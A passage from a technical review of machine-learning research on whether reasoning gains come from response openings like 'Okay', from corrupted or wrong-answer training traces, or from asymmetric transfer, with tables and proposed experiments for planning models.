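| OlympiadBench | 24.7% | 36.5% | 41.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 12.0% | 23.3% | 35.2% |
| AIME 2025 | 11.8% | 22.7% | 30.0% |

In one problem, 834 students, two-thirds of those at a school, take music, and the model has to find the total number of students. When the response opens with "Answer", the model writes 1002 and stops. When it opens with "Okay", the model works through the problem in 335 tokens and reaches the correct answer, 1251.

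The HumanEval result matters most for transfer. The model was trained with RL only on maths, so its 18-point rise in programming would count as a cross-domain gain, but two opening tokens produced a slightly larger rise without any training.

The opening explains less of the gain on harder tests. It produced about half of the RL-trained model's gain on the 2024 AIME and about three-fifths on the 2025 AIME. Those tests are small, but the RL-trained model also led on AMC and OlympiadBench, so RL probably added something on difficult problems. Qwen3-14B, however, did about as well with the opening as with RL, even on the AIME. Starting with "Alright," raised its MATH-500 score from 72.2% to 86.6%, compared with 86.8% for the RL-trained version.

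RL had made the same openings more common. Olmo's chance of starting with the chosen opening rose from 14% to 65%, and Qwen's rose from 4% to 58%. The researchers also gave the base and RL-trained models identical text and compared the models' next-token probabilities. The differences were largest at the first two positions and small afterwards.

For Olmo, they then swapped the openings in both directions.

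| Opening from | Continuation from | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Base model | 41.7% |
| RL-trained model | Base model | 77.7% |
| Base model | RL-trained model | 43.7% |
| RL-trained model | RL-trained model | 75.1% |

The whole gain is 33 points. The opening alone adds 36, while the continuation alone adds 2, which is about the size of the sampling error. But the 43.7% score for the continuation alone may understate what the RL-trained model can do. The researchers counted everything up to the first blank line, plus two more tokens, as the opening. The base model sometimes gives its answer before any blank line, so the RL-trained model starts from a finished answer.

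Longer responses don't account for the gain. The opening increased the average length from 4,800 to 6,700 tokens, but ten openings containing random tokens also lengthened the responses, and the model scored only 27% to 47% with them. When the researchers cut all responses off at the same length, the "Okay" responses did better than ordinary ones at every limit from 1,000 tokens upwards.

An opening could also help without describing good reasoning. An automated search with access to the correct answers found "Let's analyze the problem carefully", which raised Olmo's MATH-500 score to 67.0%, but "Okay" raised it much further.

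### How "chicken" became a cue for reasoning

"Okay" begins 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces in Olmo's mid-training data, the more selective text that developers use late in pre-training. To test whether this association gave the word its effect, the researchers repeated part of mid-training from an earlier version of the model, using edited data. One edit replaced "okay" with "chicken" everywhere. Another replaced the label "Question:" with "Okay," in short question-and-answer documents.

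| Mid-training data | No opening supplied | Opening with "Okay" | Opening with "Chicken" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.8% | 31.9% | 2.4% |
| "Okay" replaced by "chicken" | 23.3% | 38.3% | 37.2% |
| "Okay," also used to introduce questions | 26.7% | 0.2% | 40.1% |

The MATH-500 scores are low because this training was short. After a full-length run with the first edit, "Chicken" gave 76.9%, compared with 18.2% for a model trained on the original data.

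On one algebra problem, the model trained on the original data responded to "Chicken" by inventing a puzzle about chicken nuggets, while the model trained on the edited data solved the given problem. "Okay" still helped after the first edit, probably because it had already helped before mid-training. After training on data in which "Okay" introduced questions, the model responded to it by writing a new question.

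A similar edit worked on instructions. After the researchers replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the data, putting "Think duck duck goose" in the prompt gave 16.5%, compared with 14.9% for "Think step by step".

These experiments show that an opening can work through association alone. If every plan in a fine-tuning set begins with the same phrase, a model might learn to associate the phrase with planning, or it might already do so from pre-training. Either way, the model would be imitating the surface of the examples, but this could lead to real planning.

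An effective opening is therefore evidence that the model already had the ability, but not that the reasoning that follows is lucky or shallow. Olmo's base model solved 94.0% of MATH-500 problems at least once in 16 attempts without any help, compared with 97.6% for the RL-trained model. The base model could already solve nearly all of the problems, but it usually started in a way that led to a poor answer. This counts against the idea that RL taught a new ability.

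### Where the opening explains less

The effect depends on the model. With the prompt used for Olmo, Llama-3.1-8B scored at most 2% with every opening tested. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which already writes full solutions, gained only 2 to 3 points. Starting the response with "Okay" raised the score of the standard instruction-trained version of Olmo from 92.1% to 93.7%. An opening helps most when a model learned to reason during pre-training but seldom starts its responses in a way that leads to reasoning.

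An RL-trained version of the larger Olmo-3-32B scored 89.7% on MATH-500 with its training prompt, but 54.3% with a differently worded one. Supplying a suitable opening under the second prompt raised the score to 92.4%. A model can therefore fail a transfer test because the new wording doesn't lead it to its usual opening, even though it could have solved the problems from there.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) attributes a much smaller share of the gain to the first word. The RL-trained model usually began with "Alright", and making the base model begin the same way recovered 35% of the gain. The researchers then also used the RL-trained model's choices for some later tokens where the two models disagreed, which brought the total recovered to 90.5%.

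To test whether the later changes helped only by making the base model's choices less random, the researchers had it use its own most likely token at the same points. Accuracy was 14.7%, compared with 13.2% with the opening alone and 18.4% with the RL-trained model's tokens. Most of the later benefit therefore came from the particular tokens RL had taught the model to choose.

The length of the supplied opening also affects what the test can show. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) used the first 20 tokens, about a sentence, from a simplified version of an RL-trained model.

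The paper reports that the base model, continuing from the 20 supplied tokens, came close to the performance of the fully trained one. But 20 tokens are enough to state a method, such as "work backwards from the goal", so this result is weaker evidence about surface form than a two-token test would give. As the supplied text gets longer, the share of the gain recovered must approach 100%, because the base model has less left to do.

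### How long the first word matters

An opening may affect the result only through the text that immediately follows it. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Opening*, tested this with three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which write long traces after "Okay" or "Alright" and short ones after "To" or "First". The researchers took existing traces, replaced only the first token, kept the next 199 tokens unchanged and let the model continue.

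| Model and test | New first token | Remaining tokens, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B, GSM8K | "To" | 1,461 → 419 | 88.6% → 86.3% |
| Qwen-1.5B, GSM8K | "Okay" | 48 → 510 | 74.1% → 75.4% |
| Qwen-1.5B, MATH-500 | "To" | 3,343 → 1,968 | 78.5% → 76.4% |
| Qwen-1.5B, MATH-500 | "Okay" | 266 → 2,260 | 62.8% → 70.9% |
| Llama-8B, MATH-500 | "Okay" | 278 → 1,992 | 53.4% → 66.8% |

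On the easier GSM8K problems, one opening word changed the length of the rest of the trace several times over but barely affected accuracy. On MATH-500, replacing a short-trace opening with a long-trace one raised accuracy by 7 to 13 points across the three models. Extra length may be mostly padding on easy problems and useful on hard ones, which is a reason to control for length separately on each target task.

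The first token mostly affected a small share of later positions. The 10% most sensitive to it accounted for 69% to 82% of the total difference in next-token probabilities. When Liu and colleagues stopped the model from using the first token directly at sensitive positions, the difference in length between traces that began with "First" and those that began with "Okay" shrank by 51% to 96%. So a difference in the middle of a response can still come from its first word.

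### Training on openings alone

If the opening accounts for most of a gain, training on openings should produce much of it. In *The First Few Tokens Are All You Need*, Ji, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on the first 8 to 128 tokens of their own responses, without checking whether the responses were correct. They used full responses for about 10% of the examples to preserve the usual format. For comparison, they trained other copies of the models on full responses, either unchecked or selected for correct answers. The scores below are averages over GSM8K, MATH-500, AIME 2024 and GPQA-Diamond after training on one set of 12,000 problems.

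| Model | Before | Openings | Full responses, unchecked | Full responses, correct only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.2% | 38.3% | 36.0% | 38.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 51.4% | 52.6% | 50.4% | 52.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 57.2% | 58.7% | Not reported | 57.2% |

Training on openings worked about as well as training on full, correct responses and took much less computation. But neither improved scores much, and solving one more AIME problem raises the average by 0.8 points. The largest gain was from 57.2% to 61.6%, for the DeepSeek model trained on a harder dataset, and more than half of it came from three AIME problems. Every GPQA score was below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that many answers were unreadable.

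The method also doesn't fully isolate the effect of the opening words. The prompt for the short examples asked only for a first step, unlike the test prompts. The full responses used in training could also have produced part of the gain, and training on them alone would show how much.

In a separate experiment, Ji and colleagues restarted responses partway through. The Qwen model succeeded 85.7% of the time when it continued from the first four tokens of a correct response and 86.1% of the time when it continued from those of an incorrect one, so its mistakes came later. In Olmo's base model, by contrast, the blank-line opening began 50% of correct responses and 14% of incorrect ones. The Qwen model had already been trained to write solutions, so most of its openings probably led into reasoning.

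Tomar, Nakov and Wang (2026), in *How Does Prefix Matter in Reasoning Model Tuning?*, studied the polite opening phrases that developers often delete from training data, such as "Certainly! Here's a well-reasoned..." They fine-tuned three models on 1,000 GSM8K problems, with such a phrase in 0%, 25%, 50% or 100% of the examples. The 8-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score rose from 65.7% when no examples had the phrase to 72.3% when all of them did.

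This result is not consistent across the study. In the 18 comparisons with phrase-free training on GSM8K and MATH-500, accuracy rose in eight, fell in nine and stayed the same in one. Each test had 300 problems, so even the 6.7-point rise is less than two standard errors if the scores are treated as independent. In separate runs on factual questions, the same model's multiple-choice score fell from 56.5% to 47.5%.

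It is also unclear whether the phrases opened the responses. The paper's formula adds them to the problem, before the response begins. The training records fit that reading, since the average loss on "Certainly" in the maths runs was 12.6, a probability of about three in a million. A model that had learned to start its responses with "Certainly" would have given it a far higher one.

### Testing a planning model

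Suppose a model fine-tuned on block plans has also improved on deliveries. Four tests can help locate the source of the gain.

- **Give the base model the fine-tuned model's opening.** Researchers should sample an opening for each problem and try several lengths, such as 2, 20 and 100 tokens. Random openings and openings from other problems serve as controls.
- **Make the fine-tuned model continue from the base model's opening.** The opening should stop before the base model has committed itself to an action or an answer.
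- **Compare next-token probabilities at each position.** Both models must read the same text, including the same opening. The usual measure is the KL divergence, Σ p(v) log(p(v)/q(v)), where p and q are the two models' probabilities for each possible token v.
- **Score the first planned step separately from the whole plan.** VAL can check whether the step is legal, and a conventional planner can check whether it brings the goal closer.

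The position test can pick up differences that don't matter, such as a preference for one synonym over another. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) checks which differences matter by inserting a few of the RL-trained model's tokens into the base model's responses, and vice versa. A difference matters if the swap changes the score.

Three explanations of the gain lead to different predictions. The first applies only to the block score, because copying "unstack" could not improve deliveries.

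| Test | Copied first step | Opening that elicits planning | Strategy learned for the whole plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model with the fine-tuned model's opening | Block score rises, delivery score doesn't | Both scores rise | Neither score changes much |
| Fine-tuned model with the base model's opening | Block gain disappears | Both gains disappear | Most of both gains remain |
| Differences by position | At the first action | In the first few tokens | Wherever the model chooses a step |
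| First step and whole plan | First step improves most | Both improve | Both improve |

Scoring the first step is most useful for detecting copied beginnings. Belcamino's model, which made legal moves in new domains but then drifted away from the goal, could score well on first-step legality without completing any plans. The score can't distinguish between the other two explanations, since both predict better steps throughout the plan.

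Unlike "Okay", the opening of a plan can give away part of the solution. If a model writes actions without any reasoning, its opening is the first action, such as "unstack C from A". A fair control would give the base model a correct first action chosen by a conventional planner. If that helps as much as the fine-tuned model's opening, the opening helped because it was correct, not because of its wording.

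A model that has learned a strategy might also start its answer with words such as "Work backwards from the goal". If the base model can carry out the strategy when given those words, fine-tuning mainly taught it when to use the strategy. If it can't, fine-tuning must also have changed what the model writes after those words.

Results from RL may not carry over to supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on plans, because SFT often uses a stronger model's solutions and so could change the continuation much more. The Countdown experiment by Ren and colleagues would be a good test of this. Starting the response with "Alright," raised Qwen3-14B-Base's MATH-500 score by 14 points with no training. Training on Countdown traces raised it by about as much, although the prompts differed. Giving the base model the Countdown-trained model's openings, under the same prompt, would show how much of that apparent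 transfer came from the openings.

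## Do the worked solutions have to be right for training to help?

Worked solutions can contain mistakes and still help, but they usually have to be mostly sound. In maths, models keep most of the gain from training when the solutions have wrong final answers, but lose it when the steps are in random order or the methods are nonsensical. The main exception is small maze-solving models, which learned as much from reasoning about the wrong maze as from reasoning about the right one.

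### The corruption test

Suppose a model gets better at planning deliveries after training on block-stacking plans with written reasoning. Researchers can train another copy on the same block problems, with the reasoning damaged but its length, its style and the final plans unchanged. This copy should also improve at deliveries if the first one gained from the format, length or stock phrases of the reasoning, but not if it gained by learning the procedure.

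The result is easiest to read as the share of the gain that survives:

(score after corrupted training − base score) / (score after intact training − base score)

If the base model solves 40% of deliveries, intact block plans raise this to 50% and corrupted ones to 48%, then 80% of the cross-domain gain has survived. (Renaming symbols is not a corruption in this sense, because the reasoning stays sound.)

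Damaged examples can teach bad habits, so a score far below the base model's is a sign of harm and little evidence of what the intact traces taught. If the gain survives the damage, the procedure was not needed to produce it, but the model trained on intact traces may still have learned and used the procedure.

### Search traces from the wrong maze

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained models with about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through 30-by-30 mazes. The reasoning they were trained on was a trace, or step-by-step record, of A*, a standard search algorithm. A* repeatedly examines the cell with the lowest g + h, where g is the number of steps from the start and h is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal. The trace has a line for every cell that A* discovers or examines, so a program can replay it and find the first illegal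 step.

For the corrupted version, the researchers shuffled the traces between mazes. Each example still ended with the correct path for its own maze, but the search before it came from a maze with different walls, start and goal.

One training set had 500,000 mazes made with Wilson's algorithm, which produces mazes without loops, and the other had 500,000 mazes made by scattering walls at random. The tests used 1,000 mazes of each of five kinds, including two more without loops (Kruskal and depth-first) and open caves carved by a random "drunkard's walk". The table gives the percentage of mazes solved and, in brackets, the percentage of those solutions that followed a valid trace, both rounded to the nearest whole number.

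| Training set | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, paths only | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wilson, correct traces | 80 (98) | 83 (97) | 54 (92) | 0 | 0 |
| Wilson, swapped traces | 83 (0) | 85 (0) | 53 (0) | 12 (0) | 0 |
| Random walls, correct traces | 41 (89) | 45 (93) | 20 (85) | 62 (85) | 56 (81) |
| Random walls, swapped traces | 46 (0) | 51 (0) | 29 (0) | 95 (0) | 89 (0) |

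Swapped traces worked about as well as correct ones after training on Wilson mazes, and better after training on random walls. The largest gap, on the drunkard's-walk mazes, persisted when Valmeekam and colleagues repeated the training with different starting values (87.8% against 66.3%). They conclude that traces can raise accuracy for reasons unrelated to their meaning.

That seems right for these models, but it doesn't follow that the models trained on correct traces had learned only what a search looks like. On loop-free mazes, at least 92% of the Wilson-trained model's correct paths followed a valid trace, so it had evidently learned something close to A*. The swapped model reached a similar score in a different way. RL then weakened the link between valid traces and correct paths. It raised the random-walls model's accuracy on its own kind of maze from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share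 of correct paths with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

The swapped models may do better partly because they write fewer malformed traces. Across the five tests, the random-walls model trained on correct traces wrote a malformed trace in 31% of its responses, compared with 4% for the swapped model. Some responses also ran to the limit of 32,000 tokens without giving a path.

It is less clear why swapped traces did so much better than paths alone. The swapped traces still list neighbouring cells and their distances, which could teach a new model how the grid works, and they supply far more text to learn from. Another possibility, suggested by *State over Tokens* (2025), is that reasoning tokens store the state of a computation in a form unrelated to their English meaning. Training on meaningless filler of the same length would help distinguish these explanations.

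Swapping some of the traces lowered accuracy, but swapping all of them did not. In a smaller experiment with 50,000 Wilson mazes, the model solved 65% of Wilson mazes with a quarter of the traces swapped, 62% with half and 60% with three-quarters. With every trace swapped, accuracy was at least as high as with correct traces. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistency matters more than correctness. Whatever the explanation, an experiment that swapped only half of the traces could have led to the wrong conclusion about the effect of swapping them all.

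### The same test on a pretrained model

A model trained from scratch has to learn what a grid is from the training examples, while a pretrained one has already learned this. Valmeekam and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 50,000 Wilson mazes, with the A* traces written out in English.

| Training | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
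| None (base model) | 1.3% | 1.5% | 1.3% | 14.5% | 0.2% |
| Paths only | 99.7% | 98.5% | 78.2% | 61.5% | 0.2% |
| Correct traces | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.3% | 53.4% | 6.0% |
| Swapped traces | 98.0% | 98.2% | 76.6% | 38.1% | 0.7% |

The paper describes these results as largely consistent with those of the small models, but swapped traces no longer gave any clear benefit over paths alone. On depth-first mazes, correct traces added 21 points to the paths-only score, while swapped traces added nothing. All of the correct-trace model's solutions there followed a valid search. By the logic of the corruption test, that part of the transfer depended on the content of the traces.

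On the drunkard's-walk mazes, however, the model did best with no traces, so learning the search did not always help. Valmeekam and colleagues point out that Qwen's pre-training may have included mazes and that it may have needed to learn only the answer format, which would explain the high paths-only scores. These results are preliminary, but they resemble the usual case, fine-tuning a pretrained model on plans, more closely than the results from training from scratch do.

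### Wrong details and wrong order

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 correct long maths traces from the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview, and on damaged versions of them. Some of the damage changed the content of the steps, and some changed how the steps followed one another. In a separate condition, they used a similar number of traces that had ended in a wrong answer.

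| Training data | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | Average of four maths tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 84.8% | 47.6% | 54.2% |
| Correct traces | 89.2% | 58.5% | 66.3% |
| Wrong final answers | 88.6% | 56.1% | 63.1% |
| "Wait", "but" and similar removed | 86.6% | 54.4% | 63.0% |
| 70% of digits randomised | 85.6% | 54.8% | 62.0% |
| All digits randomised | 5.4% | 2.8% | 2.7% |
| All steps shuffled | 81.8% | 49.1% | 56.1% |
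| All steps deleted | 79.2% | 45.4% | 49.5% |
| All steps taken from other problems | 77.0% | 41.1% | 44.5% |

(The paper prints the base model's average as 56.7%, but its four scores average 54.2%.)

Training on traces with wrong answers preserved about three-quarters of the average gain, while training on shuffled traces preserved less than a fifth. The average includes two tests with few problems, but the larger tests, MATH-500 and OlympiadBench, show the same pattern.

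Shuffling is the most informative of these changes because it removes so little. It leaves the final write-up after the reasoning intact and keeps every reasoning step, including its subject matter, its calculations and words like "wait" or "alternatively". Models trained on shuffled traces even wrote longer responses, with more of these words, than the model trained on ordered traces. Length and vocabulary therefore cannot explain the gain. The remaining explanation is the way one step leads to the next, which is close to a planning strategy.

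However, some of the damage could come from how the responses begin. After training on shuffled steps, more than 92% of responses began with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", when there was nothing yet to reconsider. A bad opening can lower a score by itself, so a better control would leave the first step in place and shuffle the rest.

The result with randomised digits shows that a model can average out random errors, but not that correct arithmetic is unimportant. If the replacements were drawn evenly from 0 to 9, then at 70% corruption the right digit still appears 37% of the time (30% left alone and 7% restored by chance), while each wrong digit appears 7% of the time, so the right digit is still the best guess. At 100% corruption all ten digits are equally likely, so there is no arithmetic left to learn, and the score collapses.

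All four tests were in maths, the subject of the training data, so Li and colleagues' corruption experiments measure only the in-domain gain. They don't show whether the order of steps also matters for transfer to other subjects.

### What a wrong answer hides

A trace that ends in a wrong answer can still be mostly right. *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a student who must choose four courses from six, including English and at least one of two maths courses. One solution correctly splits the problem into three cases, but miscounts two of them and gets 15. Another counts the same cases twice and gets the right answer, 9, by luck. Keeping only solutions with correct answers would discard the first one, even though its reasoning is better.

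The researchers read 20 wrong-answer traces from two models and found only minor problems in 13. Of 20 traces with right answers, six had faulty reasoning. *Don't Think Longer, Think Wisely* (2025) reports a related finding, that many of a small reasoning model's wrong responses passed through a point where the model would probably have been right if made to stop and answer.

Chandra and colleagues then compared traces written by Gemma-2-27B with correct solutions written by people. On GSM8K, Gemma-2-2B reached 40% after training on wrong-answer traces and 29% after training on the human solutions. For Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were 59% and 39%. The researchers think text from a language model is easier for another model to learn from because it is closer to what that model would write. In support of this, a 9-billion-parameter model scored 37% on MATH-500 after training on human solutions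 reworded by Gemma, compared with 30% after training on the originals.

But a familiar style was not enough for training to help. The researchers also prompted Gemma to write completely flawed solutions. In one, the number of lemons needed for 4 gallons of lemonade depends on the square root of 24 and the cube root of 4. At the start of training, Gemma-2-2B predicted these solutions about as easily as the correct traces, but it learned nothing useful from them.

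| Share of flawed traces | Best MATH-500 score during training |
|---|---|
| 0% | 23% |
| 25% | 18% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 75% | 12% |
| 100% | 8% |

The base model scored 12% without examples in its prompt, so training entirely on nonsense did harm.

Correctness also mattered in the number game Countdown. Three small models scored 34% to 38% when trained on traces that reached the right answer, but only 16% to 21% when trained on traces that reached a wrong one. A nearly correct solution is less useful in a puzzle where every operation has to fit, and the same is true of formal planning.

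### Do wrong answers help in other subjects?

Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, make the stronger claim that wrong-answer traces transfer better than right-answer ones. They fine-tuned five models on maths traces from Qwen3-8B, using either only right-answer traces or only wrong-answer ones. In maths, the models trained on right-answer traces scored less than a point higher on average. These are the results on the planning benchmark ACPBench and the broader MMLU-Pro.

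| Model | ACPBench: base | Right answers | Wrong answers | MMLU-Pro: base | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 23.3% | 30.2% | 33.1% | 12.5% | 25.6% | 39.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.8% | 33.4% | 39.0% | 26.6% | 32.7% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 37.0% | 46.6% | 48.7% | 35.8% | 47.2% | 67.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 38.6% | 50.0% | 51.8% | 39.8% | 54.3% | 73.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.2% | 31.2% | 33.3% | 0.5% | 23.2% | 36.2% |

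Tian and colleagues argue that mistakes are more varied than correct solutions, so a model trained on them is less likely to learn shortcuts that work only in maths. The advantage of training on mistakes is consistent across models, but its size on MMLU-Pro is suspicious. Llama's score on MMLU, an easier multiple-choice test, fell from 66.5% to 42.0% after training on right answers but only to 62.1% after training on wrong ones. A model that has learned to finish with a number may fail to give the letter required for marking, and the two training sets may have differed in how strongly they reinforced that habit.

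It is also unclear how flawed the incorrect traces were. Gemini 2.5 Pro classified the errors in 3,660 of them, putting 2,599 in a category called "Evaluation System" and only 195 under logical errors. If "Evaluation System" refers to the marking of answers, most of these traces may contain no serious mistake in reasoning.

A newer experiment instead found that incorrect solutions worked about as well as correct ones. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 maths problems, then trained four models on either the 22,222 correct solutions or the 25,778 incorrect ones. Training on incorrect solutions produced 94.7% of the maths gain from training on correct ones. With ordinary SFT, the two kinds of training gave average scores within 2 points of each other on science, programming and general questions.

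The researchers also applied the test directly to transfer, by training on science questions and testing on maths.

| Model | Maths score before | After science, right answers | After science, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 6.9% | 27.2% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.1% | 44.6% | 43.7% |

At least 96% of the cross-domain gain remained. But correct maths traces had given scores of only 26.5% and 42.8%, so science traces helped in maths as much as maths traces did. This suggests that training mostly drew out an ability the models already had. Before training, the larger model solved 62.8% of the maths problems at least once in 16 attempts, and training on correct maths traces raised this only to 69.6%. Mistakes in the examples may matter little when a model already has the ability and only needs to use it reliably.

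Yu and colleagues found further support for this by training larger models only on problems they could already solve at least seven times in eight. The models improved nearly as much as they did when trained on a random selection of problems. The researchers conclude that long traces mainly teach a model to organise what it knows into sustained reasoning. They acknowledge that many of their incorrect traces were nearly correct, so the finding applies to local slips and not to a breakdown of the reasoning.

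Hard problems produce more wrong solutions, so sorting solutions by their answers gives the wrong-answer training set harder problems as well as more mistakes. The effects of the harder problems and the mistakes could cancel out, or the harder problems could account for Tian's advantage. Pairing one right and one wrong solution to each problem would avoid this.

### Corrupted training sets for a planning study

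If training on corrupted solutions still helps, the gain could come from several features of the examples, including their length, vocabulary, format and correct final plan. A new study therefore needs several corrupted sets, each removing something different. The sets below all keep the correct final plan and are for a model trained on block plans and tested on deliveries.

| Reasoning in the training set | What the corruption removes | What it means if the delivery gain survives |
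|---|---|---|
| None | All the reasoning | The plans were enough |
| Meaningless filler of the same length | Everything except length | Extra tokens before the plan were enough |
| Reasoning from another block problem | The link to the problem | Format, vocabulary or general facts about blocks were enough |
| The right steps, shuffled after the first | The order | The order of the steps was unnecessary |
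| The right order, with some block positions misstated | Accuracy in the details | Local mistakes did little harm |
| Fluent reasoning that builds towers from the top down | The sound procedure | Sounding like a planner was enough |

If the model has learned a planning strategy, training on solutions with misstated positions should still give most of the gain, while training on shuffled steps or an unsound procedure should give none. Every training set should use the same problems, and a program should check that each corruption broke what it was meant to break. Researchers should try several levels of corruption, because the half-swapped mazes and the 70% of random digits both gave a misleading picture of full corruption. They should also check the reasoning the trained models write in the tests, because a model trained on corrupted examples may still reason soundly.

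Each model needs to be tested on blocks as well as on deliveries, because corrupting the training traces could remove the cross-domain gain without removing the in-domain gain. Qwen3-8B showed this pattern on mazes. After training on swapped traces, it solved nearly all Wilson mazes but did not get the improvement on depth-first mazes that correct traces had given.

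## What does it mean when transfer runs mainly one way?

One-way transfer often means only that the two models were trained on data of different size or variety, or on different schedules. Training repeatedly on a small dataset, instead of once on a large one, can more than double a model's score. Some asymmetries remain when the datasets are closely matched, but they may depend more on the target task than on the source task.

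### An invented case

Suppose researchers have 10,000 delivery problems and 1,000 block problems. The deliveries vary in maps, vans and obstacles. The block problems are all alike, and each starts with a single tower that has to be taken down. The researchers fine-tune one copy of the base model on each dataset for three passes. The scores in this example are invented.

| Training data | Deliveries solved | Block problems solved |
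|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 30% | 40% |
| 10,000 varied deliveries | 75% | 52% |
| 1,000 similar block problems | 31% | 70% |

Training on deliveries added 12 points on blocks, while training on blocks added 1 point on deliveries. This difference has at least seven possible explanations, one of which is that delivery planning is the more general skill.

Three of them concern the training. The delivery set has ten times as many problems as the block set, its problems are more varied, and training on it takes about 938 steps, compared with 94 for the block set.

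The strategies could also differ in scope, and only this explanation supports the tempting conclusion. A delivery problem requires the model to order actions and choose a route, while a block problem requires only the ordering. Training on deliveries would then cover everything the block problems need, but training on block problems would not cover choosing a route.

The base model may also have seen many block problems in pre-training, in which case almost any practice at planning might bring out its ability to solve them. Or the delivery plans may have taught an answer format that works on both tests, while the block plans taught one that works only on the block test.

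Finally, the base model's score of 40% rules out the possibility that it already solved nearly all block problems, which would have left it little to learn from training on them and transfer to other tasks.

### Experiments that separate the explanations

The number of training steps affects every other comparison. The researchers train on the 1,000 block problems for 938 steps and use the same number for all further runs.

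Next, the researchers cut the deliveries to a random sample of 1,000, which matches the block set in size but keeps most of the variety. Another run uses 1,000 deliveries that are as alike as the block problems, for example with one van, one map and the same first action. Last, they generate 10,000 block problems of the original kind. The results should differ depending on which of the explanations left after checking the base score is correct.

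| Explanation | 1,000 blocks, 938 steps: gain on deliveries | 1,000 varied deliveries: gain on blocks | 1,000 similar deliveries: gain on blocks | 10,000 similar blocks: gain on deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More steps | Appears | Remains | Remains | Appears |
| More data | Still none | Shrinks | Shrinks | Appears |
| More variety | Still none | Mostly remains | Shrinks | Still none |
| Delivery strategies include block strategies | Still none | Remains | Remains if these deliveries need ordering | Still none |
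| Pre-training covered blocks better | Still none | Remains | Remains | Still none |
| Only deliveries teach the shared format | Still none | Remains | Remains | Still none |

The last three explanations predict nearly the same results, so separate tests are needed to distinguish them. If pre-training is the reason, training on an unrelated planning task should also raise the block score, and the base model should solve many block problems at least once in a large number of attempts. If format is the reason, the gain should disappear when researchers count only readable answers or give the base model the format in its prompt.

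Researchers can test whether the delivery strategies include the block strategies by training models separately on two kinds of delivery. One kind would need careful ordering but have only one possible route, and the other would need a choice of route but little ordering. If the delivery strategies do include the block strategies, only training on the first kind should help on blocks. Adding separate practice at choosing routes to the block training should also produce the missing gain on deliveries.

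Several explanations can be partly true, so plotting the cross-domain gain against training size is better than comparing two sizes. The researchers could train on 250, 500, 1,000 and so on up to 10,000 problems from each domain, keeping the number of steps fixed. If the two curves match, the original asymmetry arose because the datasets differed in size. If the delivery curve is higher at every size, the number of problems does not explain the asymmetry.

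*PLAN-TUNING* would have needed such controls even if it had reported transfer between GSM8K and MATH, because its two training sets differed in size.

### An error bar for the difference

A common mistake is to test each gain separately. If one gain is 5 points and the other is 2, each with a standard error of 2, only the 5-point gain is clearly above zero. But the difference between them is 3 points with a standard error of 2.8, so the experiment has not shown that the two directions differ.

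The quantity to test is

D = (gain on B after training on A) − (gain on A after training on B)

The two gains come from different test problems, so their sampling errors are independent and

SE(D) = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

where SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the gains.

Suppose each test in the invented case has 500 problems. After training on deliveries, the model solved 90 block problems it had previously failed and failed 30 it had previously solved, a gain of 12 points with a standard error of 2.1. After training on blocks, it solved 40 delivery problems it had previously failed and failed 35 it had previously solved, a gain of 1 point with a standard error of 1.7. The two gains differ by 11 points, with a standard error of 2.7 and a 95% interval of about 6 to 16 points.

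That interval does not include variation between training runs. If the standard deviation between seeds is 4.4 points, as in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, one run in each direction gives a total standard error of about 6.8 points. The interval then runs from −2 to 24 points, which includes zero. Five runs in each direction would narrow it to about 3 to 19 points.

A second difficulty is that the gains are measured on different tests, and a point on one may not be equivalent to a point on another. Ren and colleagues used maths and programming datasets of about 20,000 examples each. Training on maths raised the programming score by 17.6 points, while training on programming raised the maths score by 17.9 points on MATH-500 and 45.6 on AIME 2024. Transfer looks about equal in both directions if maths is measured by MATH-500, but much stronger from programming to maths if it is measured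 by AIME 2024.

Dividing each gain by the gain from training on the target's own subject makes the two directions somewhat easier to compare. On programming, maths training produced 60% of the gain that programming training did. Programming training produced 103% of the gain that maths training did on MATH-500, and 89% on AIME. By this measure, transfer was more complete from programming to maths than from maths to programming, although the two datasets also had different teachers.

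### Which dataset is smaller?

A dataset can be smaller because it has fewer distinct examples, because fewer examples are shown during training, or because it contains less text in total. Ren and colleagues' experiment with training schedules shows how much this distinction matters. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on long maths solutions in three ways, each taking 640 steps.

| Distinct examples | Passes | Examples per step | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench (programming) | GPQA-Diamond (science) | IFEval (instructions) |
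|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 8 | 256 | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| 2,500 | 8 | 32 | 61.7% | 51.7% | 59.9% | 63.4% |
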